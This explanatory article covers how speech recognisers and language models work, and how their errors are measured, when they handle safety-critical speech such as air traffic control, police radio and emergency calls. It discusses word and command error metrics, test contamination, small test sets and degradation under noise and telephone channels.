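# Error rates of speech and language models in safety-critical communication under noise and domain shift

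## Speech recognition, language models and safety-critical communication

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded or live speech into text. A language model is software that predicts text, and modern ones can summarise a passage, translate it or extract specific facts from it. Together, they can turn a pilot's radio call into an entry on a controller's screen, or a phone call to an ambulance service into a structured record. Developers are building and testing such systems for air traffic control, police radio, emergency calls, clinical speech and written safety reports.

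Speech recognisers and language models learn mostly from audiobooks, web videos and web pages rather than safety-critical communication. Recognisers now do very well on clear, read speech, but *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), still describes the problem of transcribing any speaker in any environment as "far from solved".

### Three exchanges

Communication is safety-critical when someone will act on a message soon after hearing it and a wrong word could get a person hurt. Air traffic control is the most disciplined example. Many aircraft share one radio frequency, so pilots must listen constantly for their callsign, the spoken name that identifies whom a message is for. Pellegrini, Farinas and colleagues (2018) write in *The Airbus Air Traffic Control speech recognition 2018 challenge* that pilots must also understand the controller through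 noise and unfamiliar accents, and remember long instructions.

In an invented exchange, a controller says "Skytravel one two alfa bravo, descend flight level one one zero". Flight level one one zero is roughly 11,000 feet. The pilot has to repeat the instruction in what is called a readback, and answers "descend flight level one zero zero". Only one word has changed, but the aircraft is now heading a thousand feet too low, possibly towards other traffic. The controller is listening for such errors and corrects this one. The flight level is a critical slot, a part of an instruction that makes the whole instruction dangerous if it is wrong. The callsign is also a critical slot, because a correct instruction can do harm if the wrong aircraft follows it.

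Police radio follows looser conventions. Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, collected about 62,000 transmissions from the Chicago police. Officers and dispatchers there first confirm who is speaking. A unit gives its callsign, such as "fourteen twelve" for the car patrolling beat 1412, and the dispatcher answers before any information passes. The message follows, as in this real transmission: "we got first floor I think it's apartment number F one or L one". The listener acknowledges with "ten four". Because the officer is unsure of the letter, even a perfect transcript would not tell the next officer which apartment it is.

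The caller in an emergency call is not a trained speaker. In another invented example, a caller says that her father has collapsed and that they are at fifteen Marlow Road. The call-taker repeats the address because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike on a phone, and confusing them could send the ambulance to the wrong house. The caller may not notice a mistake in the repeated address if she is crying or has started describing her father's breathing.

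People already mishear one another on these channels, and the procedures are designed to allow for it. Transcribers marked at least one stretch as unintelligible in about 13% of the Chicago transmissions. When researchers played clips to serving officers in interviews, many asked to hear them again. A person who misses a word can ask for it, but a recogniser outputs its best candidate unless somebody has built in a way to flag uncertain output.

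### From waveform to words

A microphone produces a waveform, a series of air-pressure measurements. Whisper, the OpenAI speech recogniser introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), uses 16,000 of these measurements per second. It divides the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in 80 frequency bands in each window. The result is a spectrogram, which shows how the energy at each frequency changes over time. An average word in conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, so it spans about 25 windows.

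The encoder, a neural network, then turns the frames into a shorter series of vectors (lists of numbers) that describe the speech. In Whisper, two small filtering layers first halve the number of frames, leaving one vector per 20 milliseconds. A stack of transformer layers then updates each vector with a weighted mix of all the others, an operation called self-attention. The vector for an unclear vowel can therefore include information from the surrounding consonants or from a clearer word two seconds later.

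Most recognisers look broadly similar up to this point. They differ in how they get from vectors to text.

**Connectionist temporal classification (CTC)** outputs one letter, or a special blank, for every frame. The software then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. If a person says "dinner", the frames might give d, i, i, n, n, blank, n, e, r, r, which collapses to the right word. Without the blank between the n's the output would be "diner". Many frame-by-frame sequences collapse to the same text, so CTC adds up their probabilities:

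$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{A\,\to\,Y}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(a_t\mid X)$$

Here X is the audio, Y is the text, and A is any sequence of frame labels a₁ to a_T that collapses to Y. For 100 frames and a text of 50 letters, *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) puts the number of sequences in the sum at almost 10⁴⁰. The calculation is feasible only because an algorithm merges sequences that have reached the same point.

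Each factor in that product depends only on the audio, so the choice of one letter has no effect on the next. Hannun gives the example of a speaker who says "triple A", which a transcriber could fairly write as "triple A" or "AAA". If the first letter is an A, the second should almost certainly be an A too, but CTC cannot express this. It therefore relies heavily on a separate language model to make the output read like language. Hannun also sees an advantage in a CTC recogniser having fewer built-in assumptions about wording, because engineers can swap in a new language model when the subject changes.

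**A transducer**, proposed by Graves (2012) in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, also takes its earlier output into account. A second network, the prediction network, processes the text output so far, and the system combines its result with the encoder's vector for the current frame. At each step the transducer either outputs a symbol and stays on the same frame, or outputs nothing and moves on to the next one. The encoder in Graves's original version also processed the audio backwards, so it needed the whole recording, but a transducer whose encoder runs only forwards can produce text while a person is still talking. This makes transducers well suited to live radio, and *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, a survey by Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), describes them as a dominant design for commercial live transcription.

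**An encoder-decoder** such as Whisper goes furthest. Its decoder writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and every token depends on the audio and on all the tokens before it:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},X)$$

Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments. Control markers for the language and the task (transcription or translation into English) come before the text, and the decoder should output a separate marker instead if nobody is speaking. The decoder can also be given the previous segment's text to help with ambiguous audio. Radio traffic fits this format awkwardly. Approach-control transmissions in the Airbus data averaged about 4.5 seconds, so most of a 30-second window would be padding, and there is little surrounding speech to help resolve a doubtful word.

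A decoder that conditions on its own earlier output is more fluent, but it can also hallucinate, producing fluent text with no basis in the audio. An early sign of this appeared during Whisper's development, when models tended to insert plausible but nearly always wrong names for the people speaking. Many web transcripts label their speakers, so the training had rewarded such guesses. Radford and colleagues removed the behavior with a further round of training on transcripts without speaker labels.

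### What happens when the audio is weak

All of these designs mix two kinds of evidence: what the audio supports, and which word sequences are common. With a separate language model the mixing is explicit. The software keeps a handful of candidate transcripts and ranks them by a combined score, which Tabrej and colleagues write as

$$\log P_{\text{audio}}(Y\mid X)+\alpha\,\log P_{\text{LM}}(Y)$$

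where α sets how much the language model counts.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of noise. Suppose a controller says "one one zero". With clear audio, the acoustic evidence gives odds of nine to one for that phrase over "one zero zero". The language model gives odds of three to one for "one zero zero", because that phrase was more common in its training text. With α at 1 the odds multiply, and the right phrase wins by three to one. If noise reduces the acoustic odds to eleven to nine while the language model's odds stay the same, the wrong phrase wins by about five to two, and the transcript still looks normal. Transducers and encoder-decoders have a similar bias towards familiar wording, but it is part of the network itself, so engineers cannot simply turn it down.

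### Learning before the transcripts arrive

Training a recogniser from scratch takes thousands of hours of transcribed speech. Nobody has that much transcribed air traffic or police radio. Self-supervised pre-training reduces the need for transcripts by learning from audio alone.

The best-known example is wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). The network turns raw audio into a series of vectors, and training hides about half of them, in stretches averaging 300 milliseconds. For each hidden position, the network must distinguish the true sound unit from 100 wrong ones taken from the same recording. To do this, it must learn how speech sounds follow one another. The researchers then add an output layer and fine-tune the network by training it further on a small transcribed set, using CTC.

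A recogniser pre-trained on 53,000 hours of untranscribed audio, then trained on ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 short recordings), reached a word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, of 4.8% on the cleaner half of a standard audiobook test and 8.2% on the harder half. But the untranscribed audio also came from audiobooks, and a separate language model helped to choose the words. In a smaller version of the system trained on the same ten minutes of speech, replacing a simple language model with a transformer cut the error rate on the cleaner half from 9.1% to 6.9%. The experiment therefore shows that a recogniser can manage with very few transcripts when everything else matches the test, a condition that a noisy control-tower frequency does not meet.

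OpenAI instead trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with existing transcripts of uneven quality. The company hoped the variety of the data would let people use the model without training it further on their own recordings.

### What a language model does with the transcript

Whisper's decoder is a language model that also takes audio as input. A general-purpose language model works in much the same way, without the audio. It splits text into tokens, turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through many layers of self-attention, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model on a vast body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions.

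To process a radio call with a language model, a program gives the model the transcript and a request, such as to list the callsign and the cleared level. The model answers without access to the recording. If the recogniser wrongly wrote "one zero zero", the model will most likely return flight level 100 in the cleared-level field. Sometimes the model uses the surrounding text to correct the mistake, but the same tendency can also lead it to wrongly change an unusual instruction that the recogniser got right.

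A speech-input language model processes audio without an intermediate transcript. An audio encoder like the one described above produces vectors, a small network converts them into the form that the language model uses for tokens, and the model processes them alongside the written request. Information about hesitation and unclear pronunciation, which a transcript would lose, can therefore reach the language model. However, there may be no transcript to check, and if the answer contains a wrong flight level, it is hard to tell whether the model misrecognised the sound or misinterpreted the instruction.

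### Domain shift

Domain shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. Radford and colleagues explain why good test scores obscured this problem for so long. A person who transcribes a test set usually hasn't practised on similar recordings, while a machine has typically trained on many hours of recordings from the same source, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Recognisers that matched a human on the audiobook test made roughly twice as many errors as the human when Radford and colleagues tried them on other recordings.

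Whisper narrowed that gap but did not close it. In figures collected by Srivastava and colleagues, a single version of the model had a word error rate of 2.7% on audiobooks, 19.7% on clean but accented speech, and 25.5% on a noisy-speech test of dinner-party conversations recorded with distant microphones.

In safety-critical speech the shift has three sources.

Aviation radio channels are noisy. *How Does Pre-trained Wav2Vec 2.0 Perform on Domain-Shifted ASR?* (Zuluaga-Gomez, Prasad and colleagues, 2022) reports that their signal-to-noise ratio is usually below 15 decibels, which means the speech has at most about thirty times the power of the noise.

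Language also makes recognition difficult. Controllers and pilots use a prescribed phraseology, such as "tree" for three and "niner" for nine, and sometimes switch into a local language while talking. The small vocabulary should help, since nearly all the teams in the Airbus challenge worked with about 2,200 words, while open-ended transcription needs 60,000 or more. But it only helps if the recogniser is designed for that vocabulary, and a general model is designed for ordinary English.

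Errors also depend on the speaker's accent, speed and stress. Pellegrini and colleagues found pilots' speech about twice as hard to transcribe as controllers'. They suspect accents, since most of the controllers in their French recordings were native French speakers and the pilots' backgrounds were far more varied. Cockpits are also noisier than control rooms, so the channel may contribute to the difference. Real recordings rarely allow the three sources of error to be separated. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues also report that data from one airport often transfers poorly to another.

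### From the speaker to the person who acts

A speaker's message passes through a microphone and a radio or telephone channel. A recogniser turns the sound into text, a language model or a simpler rule-based program turns the text into something usable, and a person then acts on it. Machines already perform, or are being tested on, five tasks along this chain.

| Task | What the machine produces | Who uses it |
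|---|---|---|
| Transcription | The words, as text | Controllers, dispatchers, clinicians, or researchers working afterwards |
| Field extraction | Separate items such as callsign, runway or address | A controller who would otherwise enter them by hand |
| Alerting | A warning, for instance that a readback does not match the instruction | The controller or supervisor on duty |
| Triage | An order of urgency for calls or reports | Call-takers, dispatchers, safety analysts |
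| Translation | The message in another language | A call-taker who does not share the caller's language |

How much a recognition error matters depends on the person's place in this chain. A controller who has just spoken an instruction can glance at the extracted fields and see that the level is wrong. A dispatcher working from a ranked list never heard the caller, and a call-taker reading a translation may be unable to judge the original, so both have to rely on the machine's output.

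## How transcription errors are counted

Word error rate (WER) is the standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy. A person first writes a reference transcript of the recording. Software then counts the smallest number of one-word changes that separate the reference from the recogniser's output:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

S is the number of words the recogniser substituted, D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the reference.

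Before it can count anything, the software has to line the two texts up. Take an invented call of 11 words: "good morning Lufthansa three two one descend flight level eight zero". Suppose the recogniser misses the greeting and gets everything else right. A comparison by position would set "Lufthansa" against "good" and "three" against "morning", and would find all 11 words wrong. Scoring software avoids this with a calculation called the Levenshtein distance. It fills in a table in which d(i, j) is the fewest changes that turn the first i words of the reference into the first j words of the output:

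$$d(i,j)=\min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+c_{ij}\,\}$$

The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a pairing of two words. For a pairing, c is 0 if the words are the same and 1 if they differ. The last entry in the table is S + D + I. For the lost greeting, this sum is 2, so the WER is 2/11, or 18%.

Now suppose the recogniser keeps the greeting but writes "nine" for "eight". This single substitution gives a WER of 9%, half that of the transcript without the greeting, yet the transcript now gives flight level 90 for an aircraft cleared to flight level 80. Losing the greeting does no harm. Helmke, Shetty and colleagues likewise say in *How to Measure Speech Recognition Performance in the Air Traffic Control Domain?* that controllers do not care whether the software recognised "good morning", as long as a mistake there doesn't affect the "descend" that follows.

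WER can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of words. If a pilot says "roger" and the output is "roger that thank you", the three inserted words give a WER of 300%. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong et al., 2025) reports a WER of 122.55% for an off-the-shelf version of Whisper on Southeast Asian-accented radio speech.

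The method of averaging matters because radio calls are short. If ten 11-word calls are transcribed perfectly and the one-word call "roger" is transcribed with three errors, the average of the 11 separate error rates is 27%, but the pooled rate, all errors divided by all reference words, is 3/111, or 2.7%. Wee and colleagues pooled their errors. A paper that doesn't give its method can be hard to compare with one that does.

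### Spelling, numbers and scoring rules

A recogniser can get every word right and still have a high word error rate if it writes numbers differently from the reference transcript. If the reference is "good morning Lufthansa three two one descend flight level eight zero" and the recogniser writes "good morning Lufthansa 321 descend flight level 80", the scoring software counts "321" as one substitution and two deletions, and "80" as one substitution and one deletion. That makes five errors in 11 words, or 45%.

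Researchers therefore normalise the texts by rewriting the reference and the output under the same rules before scoring. The effect can be large. Nareddy, Ternus and Niebling (2025), in *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription*, tested Whisper on cockpit simulator recordings and interviews with pilots who spoke German and English. The large model had a WER of 68.49% on the raw text. Converting numbers to a common form reduced this to 59.76%, and a fuller English normaliser, which also handles spelling, capitals and punctuation, reduced it to 52.08%. About a quarter of the errors in the raw score were differences in how the same words were written.

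The choice of scoring rules also affects how much improvement is reported. Nareddy and colleagues report that WER fell from 68.49% to 26.26%, but this combines the effects of fine-tuning and normalisation. With the same normaliser applied before and after fine-tuning, WER roughly halved, from 52.00% to 26.26%. About 16 of the 42 percentage points therefore came from the change in scoring.

Normalisation can hide errors in safety-critical numbers. Once "three two one" becomes "321", it counts as one word, so a callsign with two wrong digits counts as one error, the same as a callsign with one wrong digit.

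Errors in the reference transcripts and poor scoring rules can inflate WER, even on a famous test. Switchboard is a set of telephone conversations between strangers, which the US standards agency NIST used for an evaluation in 2000 and which researchers have cited ever since. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) found in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* that a script supplied with the test turned every contraction in the reference into two words, whatever the speaker had said. They hired a linguist to correct the reference transcripts and then changed several scoring rules. These changes reduced the WER of an IBM research system from 4.63% to 2.30% for the same output, and most of the drop came from the corrected references.

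Some of the other changes are more debatable. Faria and colleagues stopped counting "uh-huh" and similar sounds, partly because one commercial recogniser never writes them and would otherwise be penalised for omitting them. This is reasonable for casual conversation, but on an emergency call "uh-huh" may be the answer to a question such as "is he breathing?"

### How well people transcribe

An error rate of 5% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do on the same recording. Ordinary telephone speech is the best-studied case. Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reports the WER of a commercial transcription vendor, where one person transcribed the test recordings and another corrected the transcripts. The vendor's WER was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives.

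IBM researchers thought 5.9% looked high because an older estimate, for different data, was 4%. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, used three transcribers with good records and had a fourth check their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, traced the 4% estimate to a "personal communication" with no supporting data.

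Stolcke and Droppo argue that human performance has no fixed level, since more listeners, or listeners who could confer, would do better. They suggest that IBM's CallHome figure was so much lower than Microsoft's because IBM's transcribers could hear whole conversations, while Microsoft's vendor received separate fragments. Effort and price also matter. IBM's transcribers spent 12 to 14 times the length of the recording on the first pass alone. Transcripts that Faria and colleagues bought from commercial services had error rates from 4.3% to 13%, and the two highest rates came from services that did not label the speakers. A controller or dispatcher hears a message once, at normal speed, so none of these figures describes human performance on the job.

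Error rates on telephone speech don't show how often the most important words are transcribed wrongly. Many of the mistakes involve hesitations or short words such as "a", "and" and "it". *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) compared two human transcripts of the same conversations, about 1.3 million words, and found that people were less likely to mishear words that carry more information. It also cites an early study in which people transcribing spoken digits made errors on only 0.1% of them. A recogniser that matches people at 5% on casual conversation could therefore be far worse than people at flight levels and house numbers, but the telephone figures can't show whether it is.

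In Stolcke and Droppo's comparison, the machine's most common mistakes were mostly the same as the human transcribers', except that the machine often mistook "uh", which speakers use to keep their turn, for "uh-huh", which listeners use to agree. On Switchboard, the machine made this mistake 29 times and the human transcribers made it four times.

### When the reference is wrong

The reference transcript, which researchers often call "ground truth", is written by people who make mistakes and disagree. Zayats and colleagues found that their two Switchboard transcripts differed by 5%. They also cite a study in which very careful transcribers differed from one another by 4.1 to 4.5%, and quick ones by 9.6%. In the careful group, 95% of the differences were judgment calls about contractions, disfluencies, or fast and difficult speech.

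If a reference has mistakes in 4% of its words, a perfect recogniser will have an error rate of about 4%. A recogniser that scores 3.5% may have learned the transcribers' habits, and a small gap between two systems may only reflect which one has learned them. The IBM system's error rate fell after Faria and colleagues corrected the references, which shows how much of a low error rate can come from mistakes in the reference. The problem is worse on police radio, where some passages are unintelligible even to transcribers.

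Annotators can also disagree about what a transmission means. *Measuring Speech Recognition And Understanding Performance in Air Traffic Control Domain* (Helmke, Shetty and colleagues, 2021) defines a "gold" annotation as one that people have checked and that researchers assume to be correct. It gives the example of a pilot who says "descending flight level two five zero", which could be a readback of an instruction or a report of what the aircraft is already doing. The previous transmission would usually show which, but the annotation rules require people to label each transmission on its own.

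### Counting callsigns and commands

Because WER gives a word error in a greeting the same weight as one in a flight level, aviation researchers also count errors by whole instruction. This requires an agreed notation for what an instruction means. Fourteen European partners drew up rules that turn "descend flight level eight zero" and "descend level eighty" into the same command, with the aircraft's full callsign in front. The rules are still developing, and *Ontology for Air Traffic Control Command Annotation* (2025) describes version 3.00.

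Software compares the system's extracted commands with those in the gold annotation, using the same alignment as for WER but treating each complete command as one word. Three rates are then calculated by dividing a count by the number of commands in the gold annotation. The count is matching commands for the command recognition rate, substitutions and insertions for the command error rate, and commands for which the system gave no usable answer for the rejection rate.

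Helmke and colleagues give an example with four gold entries, shown here in plain words:

| Gold annotation | System's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AFR123, radar contact | The same | Match |
| AFR123, turn left | AFR123, turn right | Substitution |
| None | AFR123, fly direct to OKG | Insertion |
| AUA1AB, speed 140 knots | AUA1AB, no command found | Rejection |
| DLH123, no command | The same | Match |

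The recognition rate is 2/4, or 50%, the error rate is also 50%, and the rejection rate is 25%. The three rates add up to more than 100% because of the insertion. Separating errors from rejections is useful because a controller can fill in an empty field but may not notice that "left" has become "right".

The callsign recognition rate is calculated in the same way, but only for callsigns. All three callsigns in the table are correct, so the rate is 100%, even though one aircraft has been given the wrong turn. In the earlier Lufthansa example, the callsign survives both errors, and losing the greeting doesn't affect the descent command either, but hearing "nine" for "eight" reduces the recognition rate for that command to zero.

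Definitions vary here too. *Improving callsign recognition with air-surveillance data in air-traffic communication* (2021) reports both the WER on callsign words and the share of callsigns in which every word is right. In one of its tests, the callsign WER was 12.7%, but only 74.6% of callsigns were fully correct, because one wrong word makes the whole callsign count as wrong. Helmke and colleagues' rules instead give credit for identifying the right aircraft, even if the controller said only part of its callsign. Scores also depend on the list of command types. When Helmke and colleagues switched off two command types in the example above, the recognition rate rose to 67% and the rejection rate fell to zero, although the system's output was unchanged.

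Command rates can be much better than one would expect from WER. In recordings from Prague, commands averaged seven words. If errors fell at random and every word were essential, a WER of 2.8% would leave about 82% of commands intact (0.972⁷). Helmke and colleagues measured a command rate of 96.6%. Their software can tolerate some wrong words, and a list of the aircraft in the area helps it repair callsigns.

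They also argue that a lower WER does not always mean better command recognition. Their evidence is that another version of the Prague recogniser had a lower WER, 2.3%, but its command recognition rate was 0.1 points lower, at 96.5%. This is weak support, since 0.1 points is about six commands out of roughly 6,000. The results for separate command types are more informative because they show differences that the overall rate hides. The version with the higher WER was slightly better at descent instructions (99.0% against 98.3%) but much worse at instructions to fly direct to a named point (87.8% against 95.1%).

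*ATCCaps* (2026), which presents an air traffic dataset, reports a similar pattern. A version of Whisper adapted to air traffic speech had a WER of 14.85% on the test recordings, and the remaining errors often involved long callsigns and place names. Even the command recognition rate counts a wrong speed and a wrong runway equally, which risk-weighted scores are meant to correct.

### How little a clean test proves

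Suppose a recogniser handles 1,000 calls without one dangerous error. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If each call has a probability p of a dangerous error, and the calls are independent, the chance of n clean calls in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

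If a system makes no dangerous errors in n test calls, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 1,000 calls without a dangerous error, the bound is 0.3%. A single error among the 1,000 would raise it to about 0.47%. At a hypothetical control centre that issues 5,000 instructions a day, an error rate of 0.3% would mean 15 dangerous errors a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 calls without a dangerous error.

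Many specialist test sets are far smaller than this. Nareddy and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on 40 audio files. Even if a model had made no errors on those files, it could still make a dangerous error in about 7% of files.

The calculation is also optimistic, because real calls are not independent. Helmke and colleagues' laboratory data from Vienna contained 6,005 commands but only two controllers. If the recogniser fails on a third controller's accent, testing it on thousands more commands from the first two won't reveal the failure.

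### Test material the model has already seen

A test is also a poor guide to how a model handles new speech if the model was trained on the test material. Language models can be exposed to that material through text alone. The standard audiobook test, LibriSpeech, uses recordings of books from Project Gutenberg, and developers often train language models on the same books. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, and found the words of 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 development and test recordings. The figure for the English part of Common Voice, a set of sentences read by volunteers, was 10,388 of 32,796.

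Tseng and colleagues tested whether this leakage matters by training pairs of language models from scratch, identical except that one model in each pair was trained on data that included books from the test. They then connected the models to a speech encoder. The leakage had a small and inconsistent effect on WER. On the cleaner half of LibriSpeech, WER on the leaked sentences was 3.94% without the leaked books in training and 3.50% with them, but WER on sentences absent from both models' training data also fell, from 3.96% to 3.61%. On the harder half, WER on the leaked sentences rose slightly.

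The effect on probability was clearer, as the larger exposed models assigned higher probabilities to leaked sentences. A developer who used a leaked test to set a confidence threshold could therefore misjudge when the system is uncertain. The experiments used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the effect on text prediction was strongest in the largest, so the results don't rule out bigger effects in commercial models.

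Outsiders can't easily check what those commercial models were trained on. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) cites signs that GPT-4's training data included LibriSpeech and another public speech test. It also cites a warning that such checks are unreliable on closed models, because these have safeguards against reproducing their training text. To avoid the problem, the study recorded a new test from unpublished text.

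An older problem is that test speakers can also appear in the training data. Saon and colleagues pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers did, some of them in as many as eight conversations, and suspected that recognisers were memorising voices. Stolcke and Droppo found that their recogniser had a lower error rate on these 36 speakers (5.9%) than on the four unfamiliar ones (7.5%). But human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, showed nearly the same gap (6.0% against 7.7%), so the unfamiliar speakers were probably harder to understand. With only four unfamiliar speakers, though, the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit from familiarity.

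Reports of aviation tests often don't state whether the same speakers appear in both the training and test data. Nareddy and colleagues divided their recordings into 158 training files and 40 test files, and Wee and colleagues used 70% of their data for training and 15% for the final test, but neither paper reports whether speakers overlapped. Overlap could hide errors that the system would make on new voices. Helmke and colleagues measured a WER of about 13.5% on the Prague recordings with a recogniser adapted to just one speaker, compared with 2.3% for their best version. Part of that gap may come from having less training data, but a controller who joins after the system is installed will also be a new voice.

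## Noise, radio channels and telephone lines

Speech reaches the recogniser through a microphone, a radio or telephone link, and any equipment that stores or forwards the audio. Engineers call all of this the channel. It adds noise and removes some of the speech. A good recogniser can often cope with the noise, but it can only guess at the missing speech.

### What the channel does to speech

A traditional telephone line carries 8,000 measurements of the waveform per second. Reproducing a tone takes at least two measurements per cycle, so nothing above 4,000 cycles a second (4 kHz) survives. Vowels come through well because most of their energy is below that limit. Much of the energy in "s" and "f" is above it, and without that energy the two sounds are easy to confuse, which is why people spelling a name over the phone say "S for sugar".

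Whisper works with audio at 16,000 samples per second, so software has to convert phone recordings first. The conversion adds samples but can't restore the lost frequencies, and nearly a quarter of the 80 frequency bands in the spectrogram stay almost empty. This gap need not cause many errors if the training audio has it too. Recognisers trained on similar calls, for example, make few errors on the Switchboard telephone conversations. A recogniser trained on audio with a wider range of frequencies is more likely to perform poorly on phone recordings.

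Radio also adds static when the signal is weak, and the static can rise and fall within a sentence as a car or aircraft moves. Shouting into the microphone can overload the equipment, which then cuts off the peaks of the waveform. This clipping adds frequencies that were not in the voice. Radio users also have to press a button to talk, and anyone who starts speaking too early loses the first syllable or word. On police and aviation radio, the first word is often part of a callsign, so "fourteen twelve" can arrive as "twelve", which may be a different unit.

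Two people on a shared frequency may also transmit at the same time. Aviation radio uses amplitude modulation, and listeners typically hear a squeal with fragments of both voices. Marine radio uses frequency modulation, and the receiver tends to lock on to the stronger signal. The weaker message can then disappear without anybody noticing, and a recogniser cannot flag it if no trace remains in the audio.

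Digital radios and mobile phones compress speech with a codec, software that sends a compact description of the voice instead of the full waveform. Many speech codecs are designed for a single human voice, so a siren or a second speaker in the background can come out as a warble. Internet calls divide the audio into packets, often 20 milliseconds long. When packets go missing, the receiving software usually covers the gap by stretching or repeating the sound before it. At that packet length, losing three in a row removes 60 milliseconds of speech, enough to erase a short consonant, and the patched audio may still sound smooth.

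### Signal-to-noise ratio

The usual measure of added sound is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise:

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio is expressed in decibels (dB). At 30 dB the speech has a thousand times the power of the noise, at 10 dB it has ten times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. At −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech.

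SNR is an average, so it is a poor guide to short bursts of noise. Suppose a six-second call is clean except for 0.3 seconds of static with three times the power of the speech. The SNR of the whole call is about 8 dB, the same as for a call with a faint, steady hiss throughout. Nearly every word in the hissing call is probably recoverable, but the burst of static may have covered a digit of the flight level.

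SNR also does not reflect clipping, missing words or lost frequencies, and it is hard to measure outside a laboratory. A researcher who mixes noise into a clean recording knows the power of each, but a real radio call has no separate recording of the clean speech, so software has to estimate how much of the sound is noise.

### Tests in which only the noise changes

Researchers isolate the effect of noise by mixing it into clean recordings at chosen levels. The speakers and words stay the same, so any rise in WER comes from the noise. In 2022, Radford and colleagues tested Whisper and other recognisers this way, adding white noise (a steady hiss) or the sound of a busy pub to audiobooks. Many recognisers trained mainly on audiobooks beat Whisper when the noise was faint, but all of them did worse than Whisper once pub noise pushed the SNR below 10 dB.

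Newer recognisers hold up remarkably well in this kind of test. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) gives results for two NVIDIA models on the cleaner half of LibriSpeech, with music and other noise added:

| SNR | Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3, WER | Canary-1B-v2, WER |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dB (in effect clean) | 1.92% | 2.18% |
| 25 dB | 1.96% | 2.01% |
| 10 dB | 2.15% | 2.29% |
| 5 dB | 2.62% | 2.80% |
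| 0 dB | 4.82% | 5.08% |
| −5 dB | 12.21% | 19.38% |

Noise hardly affects the error rate down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. Below that, errors rise steeply, and at −5 dB Parakeet makes more than six times as many as on clean audio. Canary made slightly fewer errors at 25 dB than on clean recordings, which its developers attribute to the background noise in its training data. The developers ran the test themselves. Audiobooks are also an easy case, because a half-heard word in a novel can often be guessed from the rest of the sentence, whereas the context of a radio call doesn't help to distinguish "one one zero" from "one zero zero".

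A test on medical speech gave similar results at moderate noise levels. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) added hospital sounds to 500 recordings of consultations acted out by employees of the Indian health-technology company EkaCare. After thorough normalisation, Whisper's WER was 6.54% with very faint background noise (50 dB) and 8.82% at 10 dB. EkaCare's recogniser Parrotlet-a, built for medical English in India, did best at 10 dB, with 4.22%.

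Results for speech-input language models vary far more. *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of models that take audio, includes a noisy-speech test on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had a WER of 3.9% and an early preview of GPT-4o Audio had 82.2%. Newer models have since replaced both. Even closely related models differed, with 4.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 17.8% for the standard Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a buyer can't infer one model's robustness from another's. Three of the five best systems used a dedicated recogniser instead of a speech-input model and passed the transcript to GPT-4o.

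The gap between the two designs may have closed since then. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports that a speech-input model called Audex outperformed several dedicated recognisers, especially on noisy audiobooks. Its 30-billion-parameter version was only a little better than the 2-billion-parameter one. The developers attribute this to the audio encoder picking up most of the information needed for transcription. If so, a larger language model will do little to reduce transcription errors on a noisy channel.

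Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 11 speech-input models under much harsher conditions in *RSA-Bench*. They mixed one to four everyday sounds into each recording, each with the same average power as the speech, so one sound gives an SNR of 0 dB and four give about −6 dB. With outdoor sounds such as running water and children playing, Qwen3-Omni's WER on audiobooks rose from 1.72% on clean audio to 5.70% with one sound, 48.41% with two and 259.56% with three. The last figure is possible because some models stopped transcribing under heavy noise and instead commented on the audio or repeated one word over and over.

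Three of the 11 models had error rates above 20% even on the clean recordings, so noise caused only some of their errors. A model that replies to the speaker instead of transcribing will have a very high word error rate (WER) even without background noise.
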